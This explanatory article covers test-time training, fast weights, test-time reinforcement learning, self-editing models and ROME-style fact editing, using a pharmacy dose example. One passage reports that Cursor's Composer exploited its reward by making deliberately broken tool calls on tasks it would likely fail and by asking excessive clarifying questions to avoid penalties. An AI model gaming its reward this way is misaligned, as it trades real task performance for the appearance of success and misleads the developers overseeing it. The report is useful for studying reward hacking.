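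Their mathematical version assumes that the right answer is a weighted sum of many concepts, d₁ in all, only s of which are active for any one input. The model has to squeeze them into a much smaller number of features, d₂. In an example they construct, one set of output weights for all inputs leaves an average squared error of 1 − d₂/d₁. With 512 features and 4,096 concepts that is 0.875, hardly better than the 1 that comes from always predicting zero. If the model instead fits its output weights to k neighbours of the input, the squared error is at most of the order of

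σ² × s × log(d₁/s) / k

where σ² is the noise in the labels. The total number of concepts now enters only through a logarithm. More neighbours reduce the error, but only as long as the same few concepts account for all of them.

Several experiments support the account. In one, researchers retrained the last layer of image classifiers for each test image, using the image's 50 nearest neighbours from the original training set, so the update added no new information. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 per cent. A related test used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the features as a few active concepts out of 4,096. About 180 concepts were active in a neighbourhood, but about 40 were enough to classify it as well as the unrestricted version did.

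As predicted, a layer tuned to one image works poorly on others. When the team applied ten of the specialised layers to all test images, average accuracy on ImageNet fell to 77.0 per cent, below the starting point. On handwritten digits it fell from 98.6 to 36.4 per cent. These drops are the best argument for step 6 of the procedure.

If lack of capacity is the cause, larger models should gain less, and they did, both on images and on language modelling with Qwen2.5 models. The ARC results also fit this explanation, since models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights scored differently before test-time training but similarly after it. The evidence is weaker for language than for images because the team could only train language models with up to 7 billion weights, and the neighbours may have contained text that Qwen had never seen. These results therefore don't show how much the largest current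 models would gain on familiar material.

### When the update makes the answer worse

If the pharmacy resets the model after every answer, any loss of other abilities or change in refusals affects only that answer. But the update can still make that answer worse.

Overfitting is the most common reason this training helps less or lowers scores. On BIG-Bench Hard, training repeatedly on a single ordering of the ten examples gave 55.7 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent for shuffled orderings. In the agent experiments, updating after every action raised success by 0.3 points, compared with 5.0 points when the agent waited for five actions and had something new to train on. Hu and colleagues found that training on text the model already predicted very well could lower its scores.

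The entropy loss fails more severely on language models, as the TLM table shows. On some combinations of model and task, entropy-based methods scored exactly zero, which means that the output shared essentially no words with the reference answers. Unlike an image classifier, which makes one prediction per picture, a language model generates hundreds of tokens in a row, each based on the ones before it, so overconfidence in a bad token affects later ones. Hu and colleagues adapted the entropy-based methods from image work themselves, and better tuning might have improved the scores, but their results give no reason to use entropy for text.

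Training on a few examples before answering can reduce accuracy on some tasks. Akyürek and colleagues found that accuracy on evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent after such training. They suggest that these tasks require step-by-step computation, which their training on answers alone does not improve.

The step size is the setting most likely to need adjustment, and published values vary widely. The step size for the neighbour method comes from *Reproducibility Report* (2025), a replication that reused the original settings for the small GPT-2 model but cut the number of neighbours to 20 to save time.

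| Method | Weights changed | Steps | Step size | Update lasts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation task | Shared lower layers | 10 | 0.001 | One image |
| Tent (ImageNet) | Scales and shifts | 1 per batch of 64 | 0.00025 | The stream of images |
| Nearest neighbours | All | 1 per neighbour, more for long texts | 0.00002 | One test text |
| Puzzle adapters (8 billion) | LoRA, rank 128 | Up to 250 | 0.0001 | One puzzle |
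| TLM (domains) | LoRA, rank 8 | At most 1 per question | 0.00005 | The whole question set |
| aTTT | LoRA, rank 8 | 2 every five actions | 0.0005 | One agent task |

These methods use different optimisers, so the numbers are starting points and not a ranking. The right step size also depends on the task. For mathematics and logic questions, TLM used 0.000001, one-fiftieth of the value it used for the domains. Adapter size also matters. A 27-billion-parameter model with aTTT scored 4.3 points lower on the household tasks with a rank-32 adapter than with a rank-8 one.

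Some of these settings are defaults. The rotation method kept the step size from the end of ordinary training, and Hardt and Sun reused the standard values for each model. Akyürek and colleagues tuned theirs on the same 80 puzzles they used for the ablations, and acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. The pharmacy can't tune this way because it has no questions with known answers for a file that arrived this morning. A falling loss on the file doesn't prove that the answers are improving. The pharmacy could ask a pharmacist to write out ten lines of the file in plain language, keep those lines out of the training, and have the model interpret them before and after the update. If the updated model doesn't do better on them, the base model should answer.

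## Models that keep learning while they read, practise or revise themselves

In the procedures described so far, an engineer decides when a model trains and on what, and the model's earlier training did not prepare it for the update. Researchers have since trained models in advance to benefit from such updates, had them practise on questions without being given the answers, and had them write the updates themselves. Most of this work is still research, but one software company already retrains its deployed models several times a day.

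### Fast weights

A standard transformer keeps a record of every earlier token and searches all of it for each new one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. Sliding-window attention limits the search to the latest few thousand tokens, but the model loses direct access to everything before them. Fast weights, an idea from the 1980s, are weights designed to change while the model reads, so that they store information from the earlier text.

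Researchers call the reading procedure the inner loop. The model predicts each token in a chunk of text, takes one gradient step on the average loss, and reads the next chunk with the changed weights. Saka applied much the same procedure to ordinary models, which their developers had trained to predict well with fixed weights, so it was partly luck if a gradient step helped. The outer loop removes this mismatch between training and use. During training, developers run the inner loop on each text, average its losses, and adjust the starting weights to lower that average. This adjustment requires gradients of gradients because the average depends on the inner loop's gradient steps.

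A made-up model with a single weight w shows why the best starting point changes. The model will be given one of two kinds of text. Its loss on kind A is w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and its loss on kind B is 3(w − 4)²/2, which is lowest at w = 4. The inner loop takes one step of size 0.25.

| Starting weight | Loss on A, before → after the step | Loss on B, before → after the step | Total, before → after the step |
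|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.50 → 2.53 | 1.50 → 0.09 | 6.00 → 2.63 |
| 1 | 0.50 → 0.28 | 13.50 → 0.84 | 14.00 → 1.13 |

Ordinary training would settle on 3, which gives the lowest total loss before the step. If only the loss after the step counts, 1 is best. The loss on B is steep, so one step covers most of the distance to 4, and starting far from 4 adds little to the loss after the step.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, tested the outer loop on a small model with its attention removed, so it could see only the previous token. On texts of 128 tokens, inner-loop updates alone hardly improved the model's predictions. Adding the outer loop made them almost as good as those of a transformer with full attention.

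Their full method, TTT-E2E, combines fast weights with a sliding window of 8,000 tokens and takes a gradient step after every 1,000 tokens. These steps update only the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers, and each of those layers has a second, fixed MLP to protect what the model learned before. Both loops use the ordinary next-token loss, whereas earlier fast-weight layers, such as those in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), trained on a reconstruction task. In a 760-million-parameter model, switching to the next-token loss accounted for more than half of TTT-E2E's improvement over the sliding window alone.

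Tandon and colleagues trained models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters. The largest TTT-E2E model had a lower loss than full attention at context lengths up to 128,000 tokens, and its advantage did not shrink as the texts grew longer. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, two designs with a fixed-size internal memory, did worse relative to full attention on longer texts. TTT-E2E also processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention. Its main drawback is slow training, which took 3.4 times as long as for full attention at 8,000 tokens, the length at which developers do most of their pre-training.

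The fast weights did not store details. When the team hid a number in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, full attention retrieved it 86 per cent of the time. TTT-E2E retrieved it 5 per cent of the time, no better than sliding-window attention without weight updates. Saka found the same limit in ordinary models.

*In-Place Test-Time Training* leaves the attention layers as they are and starts from an existing model. An MLP block ends by multiplying a list of numbers, its activations, by a last matrix called the projection. Only this matrix changes. The model processes a chunk of 512 or 1,024 tokens with the current matrix and then updates it:

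new matrix = old matrix + step size × sum over the chunk of (target × activations)

The target is a vector computed from the tokens that come next, in a way the model learns in the outer loop. When similar activations recur, the changed matrix produces more of that target, so whatever followed last time becomes more likely. For example, if "lvl" followed "rv48" early in a document, "lvl" becomes more likely after the next "rv48". Earlier methods mostly used the current token as the target, which gives almost no such help, according to the paper's analysis. The rule also needs no backward pass through the network, and the contributions of many chunks can be computed in parallel. The matrix returns to its original values at the end of each document.

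The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 35 billion more tokens to teach it to use these updates. A comparison model had the same extra training without fast weights. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests, the model with fast weights scored 78.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens, against 74.3 for the comparison model. The scores were 77.0 and 74.8 at 128,000 tokens, and 43.9 and 41.7 at 256,000 tokens, which is twice the length of the longest training text. At 4,000 tokens, the model with fast weights scored half a point lower than the comparison model. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters gained 2 to 3 points at 64,000 tokens. The paper reports that fast weights add negligible time and memory when the model is in use, but a hospital could not afford the extra training, so the pharmacy would need a supplier to release a model already trained this way.

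### Practising on questions without answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, making those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The reward usually depends on a known answer or a human judgement, and often neither is available once the model is deployed.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on test questions, using labels chosen by vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. It then trains on 32 of these samples, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 otherwise. Training made 10 to 80 passes over each set of test questions. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, accuracy rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on problems from the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a broader set. On GPQA, a set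 of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent. The trained model did better than a majority vote of the original model, although that vote had supplied its first labels.

Part of the gain probably came from finishing answers properly. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 26 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36 per cent of those of medium difficulty, so difficulty can't explain all its failures. After training, it solved 71 per cent of the easiest problems, and its answers to them shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624, under a limit of 3,072.

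The vote can also train a model to give wrong answers. Suppose a patient has already taken 20 mg of drug K today, and a pharmacist asks how much more is allowed. Under the new limit of 30 mg the right answer is 10 mg, but the model's weights still favour the old limit of 40 mg, which would allow 20 mg more. Five of the model's eight samples are 20 mg and three are 10 mg. The vote selects 20 mg, so the five wrong answers get a reward of 1 and the three right ones get 0. The average reward is 0.625, which puts each wrong answer 0.375 above average and each right answer 0.625 below, so training makes the model more likely to answer 20 mg.

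A simplified calculation gives the pace. If these are the only two answers and p is the probability of the wrong one, then each step on the expected reward changes the log-odds of the wrong answer, log(p/(1 − p)), by

step size × p × (1 − p)

With a step size of 2, p rises from 62.5 per cent to 72.7, 79.8 and 84.5 per cent in three steps. If five of the eight samples had been right, the same steps would have raised the probability of the right answer by the same amounts.

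Drawing more samples doesn't help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error: the model may favour a wrong answer, or an unlucky sample may miss the answer it favours. With two possible answers, a probability ρ of the right one and an odd number m of samples, the chance of an unlucky sample is at most

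exp(−2m × (ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows. In the example ρ is ⅜, so a vote of 65 samples picks the wrong answer at least 87 per cent of the time, and a vote of 257 picks it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues propose more cautious updates on questions where the vote is split, and their method matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 comparisons. The method can't detect a wrong answer when nearly all the samples agree on it.

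TTRL can still work on problems where the vote is usually wrong, provided the errors are scattered. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's vote found the right answer for only 37 per cent of problems, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. The most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of the samples, so when the vote was wrong, most of the wrong answers differed from it and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". In the drug K example the errors coincide, and all eight rewards are wrong. Outdated facts are likely to produce coinciding errors, because every sample draws on the same old figure. The pharmacy should therefore not use a vote to train its model on doses.

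Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that the majority answer was wrong much more often as mathematics problems got harder. To counter this, they have a second model turn each sample's reasoning into a short program and run it, and they give extra votes to samples whose answer matches the program's output. If the check confirmed two of the three 10 mg answers and each confirmed answer counted three times, 10 mg would win by seven votes to five. On AIME 2024, the method raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15.8 per cent with plain TTRL to 20.8 per cent. The check catches errors in calculation but not in the facts used, so a program that subtracts 20 from an outdated limit of 40 will confirm the wrong dose.

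### A checkable score instead of a vote

Some problems have no known best solution, but attempts at them can be scored reliably. A program, for example, can be scored by its running time. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) presents TTT-Discover, which trains a model on one such problem, using the score as the reward.

The team used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and trained only a LoRA adapter. In each of 50 rounds, the model wrote 512 attempts, software scored them, and the team updated the adapter with one gradient step. Many attempts started from an earlier solution, and solutions that had scored well or led to good ones were more likely to be chosen. A run cost about $500.

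Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt in proportion to exp(β × reward), so a larger β gives the best attempts a larger share of the weight. If β is 2, three attempts earn a reward of 1 and a fourth earns 2, the fourth gets 71 per cent of the total weight, compared with 40 per cent if weights were proportional to reward.

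The team also drew the same number of attempts, 25,600, from the model without training it, which shows how much the weight updates added. In a contest to write fast code for a matrix operation on an H100 chip, the trained model's best program took 1,161 microseconds, the best human entry 1,371 and the untrained model's best 5,390. Training made less difference on a number theory problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, where the aim is to lower an upper bound. The trained model reached 0.380876 and the untrained one 0.380906, and both beat the previous record of 0.380924. TTT-Discover did not beat the record on a related inequality or the best human entry in a second coding contest.

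A score covers only what its designers measure. The organisers of the matrix contest noted that the winning program saved time by storing numbers at lower precision, which the rules allowed but which could cause instability in real workloads.

### Models that write their own updates

A model can also write the training data for its own update. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEAL, in which the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit". For factual text, the self-edit is a list of implications and restatements. Like the fast-weight methods, SEAL has two loops, but its outer loop teaches the model to write useful training data.

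1. The model writes several candidate self-edits for a passage.
2. For each candidate, software trains a separate LoRA adapter on the text.
3. Each updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The model then trains on writing the self-edit that led to the best answers, and the cycle repeats with new passages.

The outer loop needs questions with known answers, but once it is complete, the model can write a self-edit for a new passage without them. On passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, SEAL raised accuracy from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent when the passage was not in the prompt. Training on text written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model at the time, raised accuracy slightly less.

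The team also let a 1-billion-parameter model choose the settings for the puzzle-adapter method of Akyürek and colleagues, such as which rotations to use and how long to train. After reinforcement learning, 72.5 per cent of its choices led to a solved puzzle, up from 20 per cent. This test used only eight puzzles, all selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

In principle, a self-edit could be any program that changes the model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL limits self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed training procedure applies. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the training procedure. They gave Qwen3.5 models access to their own weights through a Python session that blocked gradients. A model could write code to change its weights, read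 its internal activations, and run itself up to 20 times on practice mathematics problems to compare the edited version with the original.

The 27-billion-parameter model had eight such sessions, each starting from the base weights. Before it could submit an edit, software tested the edit once on problems the model had not used. In five sessions the model withdrew its edit after this test. Two of the three edits it submitted brought statistically significant gains on 490 unseen problems. The better one raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent.

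That edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer that uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute. The gain seems to come largely from answers that no longer ran out of tokens. On one problem, the base model had repeated the same sentence 549 times before reaching the limit. In a session with a shorter limit, 80.5 per cent of the model's practice answers ran out of tokens, but 96 per cent of those it finished were correct. The edit therefore probably helped the model finish its answers, and there is little sign that the model learned new mathematics.

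Smaller models in the family did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion-parameter model added random noise to its weights, scored zero in each of its tests and withdrew its edits at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but their evidence comes from one family of models and very few sessions for each of the smaller sizes.

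In a second task, the team overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of each model with noise, and told the undamaged model only that some values were corrupted. The 27-billion-parameter model found the matrix and capped its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33 per cent. But it also capped values in 19 healthy matrices, which lowered accuracy. When the team applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55 per cent, close to the base model's 58.5. The team recommends that people test every model produced this way for safety and confirm it before use.

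### What is in commercial use

The clearest commercial example is Cursor, a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains it on what users accept and reject. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

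0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25 per cent. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. A model trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

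Composer also learned to exploit its reward. The company had at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty. It later asked more and more clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Engineers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A pharmacy supplier that trained on accepted suggestions would face a worse version of this problem, since a busy pharmacist may accept a wrong dose and the model would be rewarded for it.

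The weights of Cursor's models stay fixed between releases, so the models do not learn during a conversation. Each release is a persistent update to a shared model and goes to many users at once. These frequent updates differ from ordinary fine-tuning mainly in their speed and source of data.

As of early December 2026, no frontier laboratory appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights learn continuously from use. In November, Fan and colleagues still described fixed weights as normal. Laboratories may run such systems internally without saying so. An organisation that wants a general model to learn from its own work has to update an open-weight model itself or use a supplier's fine-tuning service.

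## Editing one fact in the weights

ROME edits a fact by changing a single weight matrix, and many later editing methods build on it. It is a good method to study closely because each step is simple enough to follow by hand and researchers have since tested the effects of its edits in detail.

### An MLP layer as a store of keys and values

ROME assumes that the activations entering an MLP's projection matrix, W, form a key, k, that identifies the subject, and that the product Wk is a value that carries what the layer recalls about that subject. These keys and values are different from the ones in attention. When the model reads "The maximum daily dose of drug K is", the key forms at "K", the last token of the subject's name.

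The idea of using a matrix as a memory dates from the early 1970s. If all the keys are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, W can be the sum of every value multiplied by its own key:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

Multiplying W by k₁ then returns exactly v₁, because the products with all the other keys are zero. When keys overlap, multiplying W by one key also returns a little of the others' values. A layer that has to hold more pairs than its keys have dimensions cannot return every value exactly, so the best W is the one with the smallest total squared error.

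In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where this recall happens. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, software records every internal state.
2. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, so the model usually loses the answer.
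3. In the restoration run, it adds the same noise but puts back one state from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information about the answer.

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. When the team restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that token, ten layers at a time, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence.

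### How ROME rewrites the fact

To change the limit for drug K from 40 mg to 30 mg, ROME would take three steps.

1. Find the key, k*. The model reads about 50 short random texts that each end in "drug K", and ROME averages the activations at the last token.
2. Find the new value, v*. With all weights fixed, gradient descent adjusts the layer's output at that token until the model answers "30 mg". A second term in the loss penalises any change in how the model completes "drug K is a", so that drug K stays the same kind of thing.
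3. Change W so that k* retrieves v*, while disturbing other values as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let C be the sum of kkᵀ over keys collected from ordinary text, for which Meng and colleagues used Wikipedia. Directions that are common among those keys have large entries in C. ROME looks for the change Δ that minimises the sum of |Δk|² over the same keys, subject to (W + Δ)k* = v*. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives ΔC = Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is a column of multipliers, and therefore Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The requirement that k* retrieve v* then determines Λ:

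Δ = (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and W is the identity matrix, so the layer outputs every key unchanged. Suppose also that ordinary text produced the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once, so C = diag(4, 1). The edit must change the output for the subject's key, k* = (1, 1), to v* = (1, 3).

- The missing part of the value is v* − Wk* = (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2).
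- Dividing by C gives C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1).
- The denominator is 1 × 0.25 + 1 × 1 = 1.25.
- The change is Δ = [[0, 0], [0.4, 1.6]], so the new matrix is [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]].

The last column of the table shows the result of the same formula when C is the identity, which treats common and rare keys alike.

| Key | Value before | Value after ROME | Value after, with C = identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), edited | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
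| (1, 0), common | (1, 0) | (1, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1), rare | (0, 1) | (0, 2.6) | (0, 2) |

The edit succeeds with either C or the identity. With C, the value of the common key shifts by 0.4 and that of the rare key by 1.6. With the identity, both shift by 1. Counting the common key four times, the total squared disturbance is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2 with C, compared with 5 for the identity. C lowers the total by changing the values of common keys less and those of rare keys more. In general, the value of a key k shifts in proportion to k*ᵀC⁻¹k, which is the overlap rule of the two-weight predictor with common directions discounted. "Common" here means common in Wikipedia, so a drug that the pharmacy handles every day may still have a rare key.

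### Four measures of an edit

Researchers usually score an edit on four measures. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines the first three much as earlier papers do.

| Measure | What it checks | A test for drug K |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited question gets the new answer | "The maximum daily dose of drug K is" should give 30 mg |
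| Generalisation | Reworded versions also get it | "How much drug K may a patient take in 24 hours?" should give 30 mg |
| Locality | Answers to unrelated questions stay the same | The limit for drug L should not change |
| Portability | The model draws the right consequences | A patient who has had 20 mg today may have 10 mg more |

Meng and colleagues built a test set, CounterFact, from 21,919 false statements to which models assign low probability, so that a high score reflects a real change. Its locality questions concern neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true, since side effects are most likely there. The scores below come from 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and show the percentage of tests in which the model gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative. This is a more lenient standard than requiring the model to generate the answer.

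| | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22 | 25 | 78 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100 | 88 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes | 99 | 49 | 70 |
| ROME | 100 | 96 | 75 |

Fine-tuning either spread the new answer to neighbouring subjects or, with the cap, often failed on rewordings. ROME largely avoided both problems, which explains much of the interest in it. Meng and colleagues nevertheless presented it as a tool for studying models, not as a practical way to update them. They also noted that its edits work in one direction, so teaching a model that the Space Needle is Seattle's landmark does not teach it that Seattle's landmark is the Space Needle. An edited model also makes up supporting detail. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. Similarly,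 a model edited to give a new dose limit might invent a reason for it.

### Whether the consequences follow

RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), tests portability, which CounterFact does not. One of its examples gives the musician Prince a new brother. The model should then name Prince as the brother's sibling, and take the brother into account when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings. The edit should also hold when a question refers to Prince by his full name or as the founder of Paisley Park Records. It should not change who his sister and mother are.

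The team tested three editors on five models of the time. The editors changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of these further tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt did best. Larger models handled the consequences better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors.

Later results for plain editing are no better. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that MEMIT installed 99.8 per cent of single edits from the RippleEdits benchmark in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the model then correctly answered only 18.6 per cent of the questions about direct logical consequences. MEMIT may not be responsible for some of those failures, because the questions assume background facts that the model may lack. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also warns that the benchmark scores only successful edits, so it tests different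 methods on different questions.

ChainEdit raises the 18.6 per cent to 58.7 per cent by also editing the facts that the original edit implies. It takes rules from Wikidata, such as "a person's mother is the spouse of their father", prompts the model to identify which ones generally hold, and uses those to generate the further edits. Some rules allow more than one possible edit. For example, if an edit makes two people siblings, either one's father could become the father of both, and only a person who knows the case can decide which.

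The overlap rule gives one reason why editing a fact doesn't automatically update the facts it implies. An implied fact changes along with the edited one only if their gradients are similar. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) examines this similarity as an indicator of whether an edit will spread.

### Negation and true-or-false questions

An editor can score well on reliability and generalisation by tying the subject's name to the new answer, whatever the rest of the sentence means. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editors for this, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*. They used four datasets and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and made 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. They then prompted the edited model with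 "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

On three of the datasets, the edited Llama model completed such negated sentences with the new answer between 52 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the editor. The rate was only 4 to 8 per cent on the fourth, where the editors had also installed fewer of the edits. In the reverse test, the team edited in "is not English" and then asked for the mother tongue. The model answered "English" in at least a third of cases on all four datasets, and in up to 92 per cent. Unedited models can also mishandle negation, so some of this may come from the base model.

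The design of these editors suggests a cause. A language model reads from left to right, and the edit inserts its new value at the last token of the subject's name. At "Darrieux", the model has not yet read "is" or "is not", so the edit inserts the same value in both cases. Only later computation can account for the difference, and the edit does not train the model to do that.

In the second test, the model judged whether each new statement was true or false. In one dataset, the nine editors had installed between 65 and 94 per cent of their edits in a Qwen model, yet the model judged only 27 to 37 per cent of the new statements true. Every statement matched an edit, so a model that had accepted the edits would have answered "true" each time. The share of statements judged true was higher than the share of edits installed in only four of the 36 combinations of editor and dataset, and in all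 four the editor had installed fewer than 40 per cent of its edits. If the pharmacy's model failed this way, it would complete the sentence with 30 mg but answer "false" when a nurse asked whether 30 mg is the limit.

### What newer models do with an edit

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. They object that most tests of an edit's consequences ask a model to continue a text with the final answer, whereas people normally put questions to a chat model, which can work through intermediate steps. They therefore edited several chat models and asked them, without any special instructions, questions that required combining the edited fact with another. A separate model scored how well each answer agreed with the edit, from 0 to 100.

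ROME raised the score of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 6.4 to 65.8. Most scores were at the extremes, with 57 per cent of answers getting the top mark and 24 per cent getting zero. In about 80 per cent of the correct answers, the model first stated the edited fact and then reasoned from it. Once the model has written the fact in its answer, it can use it much as it would use a fact in the prompt. Writing at length can also undo an edit. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses the term "epistemic dissonance" for an answer in which a model asserts the new fact, then denies it and never returns to it.

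These results don't contradict the negation tests, which used older models, other questions and thousands of edits. Ye and colleagues also found that the edited answer became tied to the subject. When they asked Qwen3.5 about a different property of an edited subject, the edited answer was more probable than the correct one in 67 per cent of cases after ROME and 75 per cent after MEMIT. If a pharmacist asked for the usual starting dose of drug K, the model might therefore answer 30 mg.

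Ye and colleagues trace the problem to the edit request. It specifies the answer to only one question, so many different changes to the weights satisfy it equally well. Details of the method, including some that nobody chose for this purpose, then determine which change the model gets. ROME and its successors search for v* with a large step size (0.5), which produces vectors far outside the model's normal range. Reducing the step size to 0.01 in MEMIT cut these false answers by more than did a later method designed to prevent them. A smaller step size is therefore worth trying first when editing a model with standard software.

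### Several facts about one subject

Editing the maximum dose of drug K and the interval between doses together creates a conflict. The key depends on the subject, drug K, so both edits have nearly the same key but need different values. MEMIT-Merge avoids the conflict by searching for one value that produces both answers.

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that models edited in this way recalled the facts in the wording used for the edit but often failed when a user phrased them as questions or instructions. To find out why, they added random noise to the new value in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured how much it tolerated before the answer changed. A value for a single fact tolerated noise of size 93 on average, but one that had to serve several facts tolerated only 23. Rewording the statement as a question or an instruction shifted the layer's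 output by about 26, slightly more than the value for several facts tolerated.

Part of that shift comes from C. In the worked example, suppose a rewording changes the key from (1, 1) to (1, 0.8). The edit then adds 1.68 to the second output instead of 2. With C = identity, it would add 1.8. Dividing by C protects common keys, but it also magnifies any change in a rare direction, which makes the edit more sensitive to wording. In the Qwen model, replacing C with the identity reduced the average shift from 26 to 17, which is within the tolerated range.

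Liu, Si and colleagues argue that editors do not need C, because keys for different subjects are already nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 in their example. The keys for two drugs with similar names may well be more similar than that, so the pharmacy would need to test them before relying on this argument.

### The old fact survives

An edited model may still store the old fact even though it no longer outputs it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for old facts after ROME and MEMIT edits in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained a single mask, which sets some of the edited weights to zero, on 3,000 edits together, then applied it to 1,700 edits outside its training set.

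Before masking, the old answer was more probable than the new one in at most 7 per cent of cases. A mask that set between 4.5 and 15 per cent of the weights in one edited layer to zero raised that share to between 68 and 82 per cent for unseen edits. The mask was not trained on those facts and didn't restore any original weights, so the old answers must have come from elsewhere in the model.

To see how an edit keeps the old answer from appearing, Holmov and colleagues measured what each layer contributed to the answer in two of the models. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution was 35 times its normal size, and attention in later layers drew heavily on it, while the later MLPs worked much as before. The mask removed the excess attention, and applying it during editing cut ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 per cent. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the old fact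 rather than overwrite it, which would also help explain why related facts don't change. They did not test AlphaEdit or editors that work differently.

Recovering an old fact may not require access to the edited weights. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) introduces MEMENTO, which learns an addition to the prompt that steers an edited model back to its earlier answer without changing the weights. The old fact's survival matters most when an edit is meant to remove something, such as a patient's name that the model has memorised. In the pharmacy's case, 40 mg remains in the model and could return under an unusual prompt or after later training.

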